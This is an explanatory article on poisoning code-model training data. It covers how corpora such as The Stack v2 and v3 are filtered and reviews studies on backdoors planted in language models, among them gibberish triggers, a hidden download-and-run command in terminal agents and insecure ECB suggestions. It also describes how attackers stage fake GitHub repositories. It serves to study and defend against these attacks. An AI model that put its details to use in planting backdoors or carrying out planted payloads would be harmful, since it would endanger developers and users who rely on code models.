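# Keeping poisoned code out of training data: filtering, provenance and auditing of code corpora

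## How does public code become training data, and what is poisoned code?

Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot run on large language models, programs that learn to continue text by processing enormous amounts of it. Much of the code they learn from comes from public repositories, the project folders that programmers publish on hosting sites, especially GitHub. A model's corpus is the full set of files that developers train it on. Training begins with pretraining, a long stage on a broad corpus, and usually continues with fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset.

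Anyone can open a GitHub account and publish files, so a person who wants to influence a future model can publish code for that purpose and wait for a crawler to collect it. Researchers call this data poisoning. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, first showed the attack on code completion. A few specially written files in the corpus could make models of the time favour insecure options without a marked loss of accuracy elsewhere. The existing defences they tried were largely ineffective.

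The people who assemble a corpus can try to keep poisoned files out before training starts. They can check a repository's reputation, the record of each file's origin, and whether files are copies, and they can inspect the code itself with automated tools or by hand. How much each check adds depends on what ordinary corpus preparation already removes.

### From a repository to a corpus

Most developers of code models do not publish their corpora. The best-documented exception is BigCode, an open research collaboration led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face. Its dataset, *The Stack v2*, contains more than 3 billion files in over 600 programming and markup languages. *Name of the Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how BigCode turned such files into the training set of StarCoder2, a family of three code models. BigCode used a curation pipeline, which is a fixed sequence of selection,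 deduplication and filtering steps. Suppose, for example, that a student has published a sixty-line Python script that encrypts backups, in a repository that nobody has starred (a star is GitHub's public bookmark).

BigCode took the files from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, rather than crawling GitHub itself. It used the archive as it stood in September 2023 and kept only the latest revision of each repository's main branch. The student's script therefore enters the dataset as it was at the archive's last visit, without its earlier or later versions. The archive identifies files and folders by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from their contents. Identical contents give identical hashes, so removing exact copies takes almost no extra work.

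The team next filtered the code by licence. Public records of GitHub activity listed no licence for 96.93% of the repositories, so the team ran a detection tool, ScanCode, over files with names such as LICENSE or README and applied the result to everything under the same folder. They kept code under permissive licences and excluded code under copyleft or commercial ones. They also kept files with no licence, unlike in the first version of The Stack. This step does not stop an attacker, who can simply attach a permissive licence to poisoned code.

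The pipeline then filters files by format. Fifteen volunteers reviewed about 1,000 file extensions and excluded 130 of them. Only automatic rules checked individual files. They dropped files with more than 100,000 lines, very long lines, less than 25% alphabetic characters, large blocks of encoded data, or a note near the top saying that a program had generated them. These rules are meant to keep out data dumps and machine output. A short script written by a person will nearly always pass, even if the code is bad.

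Near-duplicates are files that share most of their text without being identical. The pipeline grouped them and kept one file from each group, preferring the copy whose repository had more stars and forks (a fork is another user's copy of a whole repository). This is the first step to use a reputation signal, meaning a platform measure of standing, and it uses the signal to choose between copies. The student's script has no near-copies, so its lack of stars does not count against it.

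After that, a model named StarPII replaced names, e-mail addresses, passwords and keys with placeholders, and the team removed files that contained answers to the tests it planned to use to evaluate StarCoder2. It also scanned for malware with ClamAV, an antivirus program that compares files with signatures of known malicious software, and removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. Lozhkov and colleagues had left out the signatures most prone to false alarms, so the figure is conservative. A larger limitation is that antivirus signatures match software that does harm when run, so they would not flag a backup script with a weak encryption setting. The team removed a further 22,066 source files because their developers had asked to have their code left out.

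In the last step, mixing, the team decided how much of each language to include in the training data. It cut Java and JavaScript to 200 gigabytes each and HTML to 100, while other languages kept roughly their natural share. Across 32 popular languages, the deduplicated release held 784 million files, and the training set of the largest StarCoder2 model held 528 million. Java fell from 154 million files to 62 million, but Python only from 56.9 million to 56.2 million. A Python file that survived deduplication therefore had about a 99% chance of reaching the model, compared with about 40% for a Java file. The team then trained the largest model on about four and a half passes through its corpus.

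### What the corpora of 2025 and 2026 changed

Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in 2026, is much larger and more recent than version 2. Hugging Face crawled GitHub directly, up to 7 August 2025, and recorded 224 million repositories with 43.9 billion file entries. For more than half of those entries, the corpus lists the file but omits its contents. The training subset is 15.9 terabytes, compared with 2.0 for version 2, and contains about 4.9 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Some of the growth probably comes from a bug fix. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the team found that a bug had made version 2's deduplication discard more files than intended.

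Most of the steps are the same as before. Near-duplicate removal now runs across all languages together, and where copies tie on stars and forks, it prefers a permissively licensed copy, then the one from the earlier repository. The crawler skipped forks with fewer than five stars but set no minimum for original repositories, and the first three of these in a public preview of the training set have no stars or forks. Hugging Face's published description of version 3 doesn't list the malware scan used in 2024, and it warns that the dataset may contain malicious code.

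Other developers do set a threshold. For *daVinci-LLM* (2026), they crawled GitHub themselves and took only repositories with at least 10 stars as a first check on quality. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started from about 192 million public repositories and ended with 3.98 billion files after cleaning and deduplication. It keeps about half of each group of near-duplicates, whereas BigCode and Hugging Face keep a single file.

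The larger change since 2024 is that language models now help choose the data. *Seed-Coder* (2025) filters code using a language model's quality ratings. Tu and colleagues had a model label sample files, trained small classifiers on the labels, and used the classifiers to select about 400 billion tokens of well-presented code with algorithmic content. A model that reads code could in principle detect a security flaw that a rule about line length would miss. But the quality score in *UltraData-Code* measures how well the code is presented, so a tidy file with one bad setting may well score highly.

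Developers also use language models to rewrite the data. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes taking raw code mainly from The Stack v2 and GitHub, then using a model to turn functions and files into something closer to instructions and documentation while preserving what the code was meant to do. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes training on code reviews, question-and-answer pairs, step-by-step dialogues and translations between programming languages, all generated from real repository files in an existing collection. Rewriting might correct a planted flaw or copy it into several new texts. Because developers reuse open corpora, a poisoned file that enters a popular one can reach every model built on it, unless the developers' own filters catch it.

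### Code that arrives through web crawls

Public code enters a corpus either from repository snapshots or from the general web crawl, which includes code from tutorials, documentation, blogs and forum answers. To find code on the web, developers usually search Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for pages that look like programming material. They seldom crawl the whole web themselves.

For one dataset in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the developers used a fast pattern-matching classifier to find pages containing code in Common Crawl, then converted each page to text while preserving the code's indentation. A language model removed menus and other boilerplate, and a second classifier discarded pages without substantial code, leaving 427.92 billion tokens. In *OpenCoder* (2024), GitHub files made up 78.4% of the tokens, with web pages as a supplement. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)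 treats source files, notebooks (documents that mix code with notes and results) and web documents as three categories of one code corpus.

The checks differ between the two routes. StarCoder2 also used crawled documentation, from which Lozhkov and colleagues removed duplicates and some personal data, but they ran no malware scan on it and processed no opt-outs. Documentation made up only 1.6 billion of the corpus's 913 billion tokens, so the gap mattered little in 2024, but it would matter more in a corpus with hundreds of billions of tokens from web pages. Web pages also have weaker provenance, the record of where a file came from, who committed it, when, and whether it has changed since. For a repository file, The Stack v3 keeps the repository's name and the identifier of the exact revision. A snippet in a blog post has an address and a crawl date, but often no identifiable author. It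 also has no stars or forks, so filters based on those signals can't be used on it.

Material made to spoil training data has already reached public datasets this way. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three tools that feed AI crawlers junk or deliberately wrong text and code. They found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset built from it. They looked only for output from sources they already knew about, so their findings show that such material can get into these datasets, but not how much of it there is.

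### A poisoned file, by example

An encryption program must specify a mode, the rule for applying a cipher to a message longer than one block. The outdated mode ECB encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks of the message produce identical encrypted blocks, which reveals patterns in the original.

An attacker might publish 200 backup scripts like the student's, all of which select ECB, hoping that a completion model will learn to do the same. Each script is a poisoned file, meaning a file that someone planted in a corpus, or altered on its way into one, to change how the trained model behaves. The payload is the output the attacker wants, here the line that selects ECB. In the simplest version, the model learns to suggest ECB to anyone who writes a backup script. In another version, the scripts select ECB only if an invented company's name appears at the top, and a safe mode otherwise.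 The name is then the trigger, the text in a prompt that sets off the payload. The behavior is called a backdoor because it stays hidden until the trigger appears, so a tester who has never heard of the company will see the model suggest only safe encryption.

To measure the effect, a researcher might write 100 prompts that contain the trigger and stop just before the choice of mode. If the model completes 40 of them with ECB, the attack success rate is 40%. The researcher then needs to compare this rate with a clean model's, because honest programmers also use ECB and a clean model will have learned to use it sometimes from their code.

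The poison rate is the share of a corpus that is poisoned, measured in files or tokens. In a corpus of 500 million files, 200 poisoned files are 0.00004% of the total. If the corpus has 750 billion tokens and each poisoned file has 500, the same files make up about 0.000013% of the tokens, a third as much. Both rates describe the corpus before the pipeline processes it, but only the files that the pipeline keeps can affect the model. The survival rate of a set of files is the share that the pipeline keeps.

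A filter's recall is the share of poisoned files it removes, and its false positive rate is the share of clean files it removes by mistake. On the invented corpus, a filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would remove 180 of the 200 poisoned files and miss 20. It would also remove about 5 million clean files, so roughly one in 28,000 of the discarded files would be poisoned.

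### What each side can do and see

A threat model states what an attacker can do and what each side knows. In data poisoning, the attacker can publish material by opening accounts, creating repositories and putting up web pages, but cannot directly change the training pipeline or the model. Someone with access to the training servers or the finished model could tamper with the model directly, and corpus filtering would not protect against that.

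The defender has every file but does not know what to look for. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes a defender who knows that poisoning may have happened, but not what the triggers are or how many files are poisoned. The defender's task is to remove every poisoned file without losing any clean ones. Having every file is also only a limited advantage, because there can be too many to read. One person reading a file per second, day and night, would need nearly 17 years to get through the 528 million files of StarCoder2's 32 popular languages.

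For an open corpus, it is safer to assume that the attacker has read the pipeline's rules. BigCode and Hugging Face publish theirs, and a public tool lets developers check whether their repositories are in The Stack. The usual assumption that the attacker cannot see the pipeline fits a company that discloses nothing. The usual assumptions about scale also need caution. Li and colleagues allow their attacker a small part of the training data, for example less than 3%, which is reasonable for the modest datasets used to train a defect detector. But 3% of those 528 million files would be almost 16 million, so results from an experiment at that rate cannot simply be applied to an attack on pretraining.

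Attackers also have different goals. Someone who plants a targeted backdoor wants the model to produce the payload only when a chosen cue appears, perhaps only for programmers at one company. The attacker wants the model to work well for everyone else, because developers are unlikely to release a model that fails its ordinary tests. Good results on those tests are therefore not evidence that a model has no backdoor.

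An attacker who wants insecure suggestions in general gives up that secrecy, since anyone who tests the model on security questions can see the result. But the planted files are harder to tell from honest ones, because public code is full of genuine mistakes. A script whose author chose ECB maliciously may be identical to one whose author knew no better. The distinction may not matter much to the corpus builder, because both scripts have the same effect on the model and a filter for insecure code should remove both.

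The last aim is to make the model worse at programming in general, which some opponents of generative AI openly pursue. Zhang and colleagues examined code from a service that feeds deliberate errors to crawlers and found fabricated facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples, most of which still passed a reproduction of the StarCoder2 pipeline. This kind of attack has no single payload, so an attack success rate does not apply, and the damage would have to show in the model's scores on ordinary programming tests. Making a model worse at everything presumably also takes far more material than teaching it one specific bad behavior.

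## How many poisoned files does it take to change a model?

The number of poisoned files an attacker needs determines how good a filter has to be. Until recently, researchers usually stated this number as a percentage of the corpus. That makes a large corpus look safe, because an attacker would have to plant more files to reach the same percentage. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a few hundred documents are enough for at least one simple behaviour, even in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens. It is much less clear how far this applies to insecure code, because the researchers who trained models from scratch planted other behaviours.

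### 250 documents that teach a model to write gibberish

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). A standard run used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times, because chance affects the outcome.

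The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of unpredictability that is very high for nonsense. A rise of 50 was enough to indicate visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

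The 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poison rate fell more than twentyfold while the effect stayed about the same.

Producing gibberish after a trigger is about as easy a behaviour as an attacker could choose. Any nonsense counts as success, so the model doesn't have to learn a particular output. The trigger is a string that ordinary text hardly ever contains, so almost nothing in the clean data counteracts the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues call this kind of collapse the trivial case and list the insertion of code vulnerabilities as one of the exceptions. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, without first tuning the model for a task.

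The team also tried a slightly harder task, training the model to switch from English to German when it sees a trigger. To save computing, they resumed the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model instead of starting again. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. In another test, they used copies of the model from early in, halfway through and near the end of its original training. All three learned the switch after four batches of entirely poisoned text. (A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters.) Four batches came to about 4,100 samples, far more than 250, although the team found that packing poison densely into batches makes each sample less effective.

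The figure of 250 describes a model fresh from pretraining. Neither experiment reproduces what happens to a commercial model, which also goes through post-training, the later stages that turn it into an assistant. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, and the team's pretraining backdoors did not persist through post-training.

### A planted command that survives later training

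In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, then turned each into an agent that runs commands in a terminal. The post-training was clean and had three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for solving command-line tasks. The payload was one fixed command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it.

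They tested two types of trigger. One was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might well type in an ordinary request. The poison made up 0.1% of the corpus's tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents.

At that rate, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.7% of test prompts with the file paths and 10.5% with the unusual string. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. They argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. All four figures are averages over three runs that differed a good deal. With the unusual string, for example, the 32-attempt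 success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Larger models were more vulnerable, even though all three sizes trained on the same amount of poison. With the file paths, the attack's success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Wording also made a large difference. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% success rate, while those that imitated a conversation produced only 3.2%. The number of poisoned documents therefore means little without a description of their contents.

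The team then reduced the amount of poison. The table gives the results for the unusual string, which was the weaker trigger. Each row is a single run, and the percentages are success rates over 32 attempts at the end of post-training.

| Model | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Poison rate (tokens) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
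| 4B | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |

The result for 2,500 documents should be compared with the 20.0% in the first row, not with the 92.7% for the other trigger. The backdoor worked on only 14 of 1,000 prompts, and the rate on a single attempt was 0.07%. It seems to have been present, since the same tasks without the trigger never produced the command. But the run with twenty times as many documents did slightly worse, so at rates this low the figures are mostly noise. Three more runs with 250 documents and the file-path trigger, one at each model size, failed completely, like the two 250-document runs in the table.

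So 250 documents are not enough for every behaviour. This one needed many more, but the comparison can't separate two possible causes. A specific command is harder to learn than gibberish, and Hu and colleagues measured it after post-training, which had removed Souly and colleagues' backdoors.

A fixed command is still a fairly simple payload, since the model only has to reproduce a memorised string. Insecure code often has to fit the program around it, with the right variable names and library. A backdoor that adds a different subtle flaw to each program would presumably need more examples, or more varied ones. Other insecure code is simpler. To choose ECB, a model only has to write one familiar word in an easily recognised place. That might take fewer documents than the download command did, but none of these experiments measured it.

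### A planted preference that fades in larger models

Larger models are not always more vulnerable to poisoning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 0.13% of attempted web comments would reach a corpus. In separate experiments, they trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on that kind of poison. It was meant to make the models prefer one of two rival companies, such as Citroën over Renault, without a trigger. For each pair, the team used 40 short question-and-answer texts and set the poison at 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data.

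The preference was measured by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to two versions of an answer that differed only in which company they favoured. At a poison rate of 0.1%, pretraining moved models of every size towards the favoured company by about 19 to 21 percentage points. Fine-tuning then removed more of the effect from the larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points (about 40%), while the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.6 of 19.0 (about 14%) and the 709-million-parameter model kept even less.

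Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, and nobody has run the experiment that would explain the difference. The trigger is one possible cause. Clean fine-tuning data will rarely contain an attacker's trigger, so training on it may do little to remove the response. A preference without a trigger can show up in the ordinary answers that fine-tuning changes. But a trigger is evidently not enough by itself, because the backdoors of Souly and colleagues had triggers and still did not survive.

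The variety of the documents may matter too. Hu and colleagues generated documents on thousands of topics in 50 styles. Graf and colleagues had only 40 short texts for each pair, so at the highest poison rate even their smallest model must have seen each text more than a thousand times. Their models may have learned the wording of those texts rather than a general preference, and fine-tuning may override learned wording more easily.

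What the later training teaches may also matter. Hu and colleagues trained their models to answer with terminal commands, and the payload was itself a terminal command. With the file-path trigger, fine-tuning raised the backdoor's average success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model from 30.2% to 92.0%, probably because the model now answered in the format the backdoor needed. Chat training did not strengthen the brand preference in this way. The scoring does not explain the difference, since single-attempt success in the terminal experiment also rose with model size. However, the experiments' model sizes barely overlap, so the trends might not conflict.

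An attacker who wants every user to get code that uses ECB is attempting something like the attack Graf and colleagues tested, while one who uses a company's name as a trigger is closer to Hu and colleagues. If the trigger explains why their results differed, targeted backdoors will last longer in large models than general bad habits. Coding models also go through a lot of post-training on code, which could either correct a planted habit or bring it out.

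### What experiments on code models found

The experiments on code are older or smaller, and all of them poisoned an already pretrained model. In 2020, Schuster and colleagues attacked a code completer based on GPT-2, an early language model with over 100 million parameters. Before the attack, ECB was never its top suggestion for an encryption mode. Afterwards, it was the top suggestion 100% of the time in an untargeted attack and 73% of the time in an attack aimed at one repository. In this version of the attack, though, the attacker fine-tuned the model directly on the planted files, with no clean data to dilute them, so the figures don't show what share of a corpus an attacker would need to poison.

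Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, fine-tuned a code model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 Python files, of which 160, or 0.2%, were poisoned. They tried to make the model suggest four kinds of insecure code, including one that allows SQL injection, in which an outsider slips commands into a database query. For each kind, they gave the model 40 unfinished programs and looked at its first ten suggestions for each program. When the insecure code appeared openly in the poisoned files, at least one of the ten suggestions contained it on 41.88% of the prompts. The figure was 20.42% with TrojanPuzzle, a method that never writes out the insecure code in full and is meant to get past static analysis.

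Those figures include some insecure code the model would have written anyway. Before poisoning, the model already included the target code among ten suggestions on 12.5% of prompts for one vulnerability and 2.5% for another. The rarest payload was also the hardest to plant. Aghakhani and colleagues found only seven uses of it in the 18,310 repositories they collected, compared with 504 and 87 for the two payloads easiest to plant. An attacker may therefore need fewer files to encourage a common mistake than to teach an unusual one.

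Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested much lower poison rates in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*. They fine-tuned three models to summarize a function in one sentence. The trigger was a line or so of extra code that does nothing, and the payload was a fixed false summary, which might lead a reviewer to accept harmful code. With 10,000 training samples, one poisoned sample had no effect, but with ten, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in nearly every test.

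Wang and colleagues then kept the number of poisoned samples at 20 and added clean ones. With the simplest trigger, two of the three models still had success rates above 60% at 300,000 samples, a poison rate of about 0.007%. The third model never learned the backdoor in any of these larger sets. On the complete training set of 454,451 samples, the poison rate was 0.004%, and the simplest trigger's success rate fell to 2–3%. Another trigger reached 14.1% on one model, the best result. They count this as a successful backdoor. It is weak, but still stronger than most earlier work on code models would have suggested at that poison rate.

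### Does the count matter, or the percentage?

If an attack's success depends on the percentage of files that are poisoned, the attacker needs more poisoned files as the corpus grows, so collecting more clean data is a defence. If it depends on the number of poisoned files, more clean data gives no protection, and the corpus builder has to keep the number that get through filtering below some fixed threshold.

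Most of the evidence suggests that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found this in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, they planted a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack's success. Wang and colleagues found that poisoning 0.01% of the samples had no effect in a set of 10,000 (one poisoned sample) but worked in a set of 200,000 (20 poisoned samples).

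The brand experiment gives some further support, although Graf and colleagues did not design it for this purpose. Their settings imply that the 709-million-parameter model saw about 284,000 poisoned tokens at a poison rate of 0.001%, and the 65-million-parameter model saw about 260,000 at 0.01%. Although the poison rates differ by a factor of ten, the preference had shifted by similar amounts before fine-tuning, 11.1 and 9.5 points. The shifts were less similar in another such pair, at 11.2 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model at 0.001% and 16.0 points for the 150-million-parameter model at 0.01%.

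Other results show that the number of poisoned files does not alone determine whether an attack works. The 20 poisoned samples used by Wang and colleagues nearly stopped working when the training set grew by half, from 300,000 to 454,451. Twenty may be so close to the minimum for that behaviour that a little more dilution made the attack fail. In the runs of Hu and colleagues, 50,000 poisoned documents gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% as the model and corpus grew together. Neither a fixed count nor a fixed percentage explains that pattern, but it may be chance, since there was only one run at each size.

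Souly and colleagues suggest why the required number of poisoned files might stay roughly constant. Extra clean data dilutes the poison, but larger models learn from fewer examples, and developers usually increase model size and data together. These two effects may not keep balancing. The largest corpus in their experiment had 260 billion tokens, while the training subset of The Stack v3 has about 4.9 trillion, nearly nineteen times as many.

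The number of poisoned files may be the right measure for targeted backdoors, but the share of similar code that is poisoned could matter more for general bad habits, such as writing insecure code without a special trigger. For example, many honest programmers write code that chooses an encryption mode. If one file in 10,000 contains such a choice, a corpus of 500 million files has 50,000 honest examples, and 200 planted scripts that select ECB make up only about 0.4% of the relevant code. Doubling the clean data roughly halves that share. If the attacker instead uses an invented company's name as the trigger, the 200 scripts are the only examples of it at any corpus size, so adding clean data does not contradict the poison. None of these experiments tested the difference between targeted backdoors and general bad habits on code.

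### Why fine-tuning results do not settle the matter for pretraining

Fine-tuning is probably an easier target than pretraining. A model being fine-tuned already knows how to program, and the poison arrives near the end of training, often with little or no clean training afterwards to weaken its effect. Poison in pretraining is mostly followed by a great deal of clean text and then by post-training.

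Batch size also complicates the comparison. Wang and colleagues normally used batches of one sample, so the model was updated on each poisoned sample separately. When they increased the batch size to 32 at a poison rate of 0.1%, average success fell from over 80% to below 5%. Part of that drop may have come from weaker training overall, since larger batches mean fewer updates over the same data, and one of the three models became much worse at its ordinary task. Pretraining uses much larger batches, yet Hu and colleagues planted working backdoors with batches of 192 sequences, and Souly and colleagues did so with 1,024 in their German experiment. The drop therefore can't be assumed to carry over to pretraining.

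The studies also differ in the number of passes through the data. Wang and colleagues made ten, and Hu and colleagues pretrained with one. Repetition doesn't always help the attacker. In one test by Aghakhani and colleagues, openly planted insecure code succeeded on 72.5% of prompts after two passes but only 45% after ten. The largest StarCoder2 model made about four and a half passes, so it would have trained on any poisoned file several times. It is unknown whether that would lower the number of files an attacker needs.

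Researchers could answer the question for code by pretraining a model from scratch on a large code corpus with insecure suggestions planted in it, then testing it again after normal post-training. None of the studies described here did this. Hu and colleagues still list subtle vulnerabilities, tailored to the program a coding agent is editing, as a question for future research. For now, 250 documents is a reasonable cautious assumption for a simple behaviour with a rare trigger. The number for insecure code might be similar or in the hundreds of thousands.

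## What does it cost to plant poisoned code?

If a few hundred files can be enough for a simple backdoor, it matters how hard they are to publish. GitHub charges nothing for an account or a public repository. An attacker mainly needs labour, and loses whatever the platform removes before a crawler arrives. The best evidence on how much work this takes and how much gets removed comes from criminals who spread malware through fake repositories. None of the malware campaigns described here appears to have aimed at training data, since the operators wanted people to download and run a program. But a poisoner would also have to start by putting large numbers of repositories on GitHub and keeping them there.

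### Thousands of repositories, about one per account

*AgentBaiting* (2026), by the security company Island, describes an operation known as FakeGit. By July 2026, Island had confirmed about 7,600 malicious repositories from about 6,600 accounts. The operators copied or invented projects and gave some accounts profiles that imitated real developers, in one case with a username that differed by a single character. In each repository's README, which appears on its front page, they told visitors to download a ZIP archive containing SmartLoader, a program that installs password-stealing software. They presented about 1,400 of the repositories as AI tools or something related, and nearly 300 of those appeared in April 2026.

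On average, each account held little more than one repository. The security firm Hexastrike had found the same pattern on a smaller scale, with 109 repositories across 103 accounts, according to VPN Central's *109 fake GitHub repositories spread SmartLoader and StealC malware*. Using so many accounts requires more sign-ups, but a moderator who finds one fake repository learns little about the rest.

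Island gives no price for the accounts, so any figure for the labour is a guess. If a person needed five minutes to open and fill each account, 6,600 accounts would take 550 hours, or about 14 working weeks. The operators probably spent much less time. *The rise of malicious repositories on GitHub* reports more than 100 similar repositories, some of them written entirely by language models. Some offered only Windows programs for projects that run on macOS or Linux, which suggested to the author that the campaign was automated or had taken very little effort.

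An attacker may not need to build the accounts. Gregory's *3,000 “ghost accounts” on GitHub spreading malware* describes a network that Check Point Research exposed in 2024. It distributed malware as a service for at least a year, and users noticed nothing odd because its accounts also did ordinary things. Attackers can buy stars too, or hijack real developers' accounts. ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) describes a campaign that hijacked accounts this way.

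FakeGit was large enough for the attacks that researchers have tested on models. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to teach a model to write gibberish, and FakeGit had 7,600 repositories, about thirty times as many. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents to plant their command. Spread over FakeGit's repositories, that is about 66 files in each, not an unusual number for a software project. The attacker would still have to write half a million files that differ enough to get through deduplication. A language model could write them, but generating that many might well cost more than the accounts.

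The comparison is limited because FakeGit published very little poisoned source code, if any. The harmful part was a ZIP archive, which is not useful in a code corpus, and much of the rest was copied from other people's legitimate projects. A corpus that included all 7,600 repositories might gain little except duplicates of existing projects and some misleading README files.

A case in Sophos' *The strange tale of ischhfd83* comes closer to poisoned code. Sophos examined a hacking tool on GitHub whose code attacked anyone who compiled it, and linked its developer to more than a hundred other backdoored repositories. (Backdoored here means that the software itself contains hidden malicious code, not that a model has learned anything.)

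### How long do fake repositories stay up?

A crawler copies a GitHub repository as it is at the time of the visit, and an attacker seldom knows when that will be. If a crawler visits each repository once, on a random day of the year, a repository that stays up for six weeks has about a 12% chance of being copied, while one that stays up all year is certain to be. Deleting the repository after the visit may not keep its code out of the training data. The Stack v2 came from Software Heritage, an archive meant to preserve code even if it later disappears from its original host.

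Fake repositories can stay up for weeks after someone reports them. In *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub*, a developer describes finding a copy of his project through a search engine. The copy included his full commit history and listed him as a contributor. The only addition was a link to a ZIP archive in the README. He found a second copied project and reported both, and GitHub removed them about six weeks later.

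In mid-2026 he wrote a script to look for more. It used a public record of GitHub activity to find repositories that changed between one and 24 times a day, then checked each for the same pattern. Of 40,000 such repositories, about 10,000 matched. He writes that every one contained a Trojan, a harmful program disguised as something useful, though he does not describe scanning all 10,000 archives. Many of the repositories had been online for months, and some for over a year.

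His count probably overlaps with Island's, because the archives contain the same kinds of files, so the two should not be added together. The results of such a search depend heavily on its assumptions. His first attempt looked for repositories that were updated every few hours, and it found 14.

GitHub deleted the listed repositories within hours of the article's publication, according to the developer's follow-up, *What does GitHub’s security team even do?*. He ran the script again that day and added the newly found repositories to the article, but those were still up a month later. He concludes that GitHub removes the repositories people report and does not search for the rest. He was a frustrated user inferring this from the platform's behaviour, and he could not see what GitHub does internally.

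Others had warned of the scheme earlier. He found a Reddit post from February 2025 that described it, and CommonsWare's *Malware-Laden GitHub Follow-up* (2026) notes that its author had pointed out the same pattern the previous December. The campaign continued despite the publicity. In August 2026, two weeks after Island's report, Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026) reported that the security company Netskope had found more cloned projects that spread SmartLoader.

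These lifetimes are probably longer than those of a typical fake repository, because a script that searches GitHub can only find repositories that GitHub has not yet deleted, so it is far more likely to find one that lasts a year than one that lasts a day.

In 2024, attackers automatically forked real projects on GitHub and added malware to the copies, likely millions in all. Slashdot's *GitHub Besieged By Millions of Malicious Repositories In Ongoing Attack* quotes researchers at the security firm Apiiro, who wrote that GitHub recognised the automation and quickly removed most of the forks. About 1% survived, which still left thousands. At that rate, an attacker has to publish a hundred repositories to keep one, but a program can publish the other 99 for almost no extra money or effort.

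The operators had uploaded the copied history in the repositories that the developer's script found as new projects rather than forks. This matters to corpus builders as well as to GitHub, because The Stack v3 applied its minimum of five stars only to forks. Its crawler would have ignored most of the forks in the 2024 flood but accepted a new project with the same contents.

Poisoned training code might last longer on GitHub than malware. Malware victims complain, and antivirus tools can recognise some malware. A repository of backup scripts with a weak encryption setting harms nobody who merely looks at it, so GitHub has no obvious reason to remove it. The malware operators also kept updating their README files, possibly to rank higher in searches, and those updates made it possible to find them. A poisoner who wants crawlers rather than human visitors has no need to do this. But GitHub's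 methods for spotting automated accounts should work equally well on a poisoner's accounts, since they depend on how the accounts behave rather than on what a model would learn from the code.

A malware operator also gets paid sooner than someone poisoning training data. Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the FakeGit repositories, and stolen passwords can be sold. The poisoner may wait months for a developer to train and release a model, and then may have no way to tell whether the files were in the corpus. The low cost of publishing therefore doesn't mean that many people will find the attack worthwhile.

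### Poison made for AI crawlers

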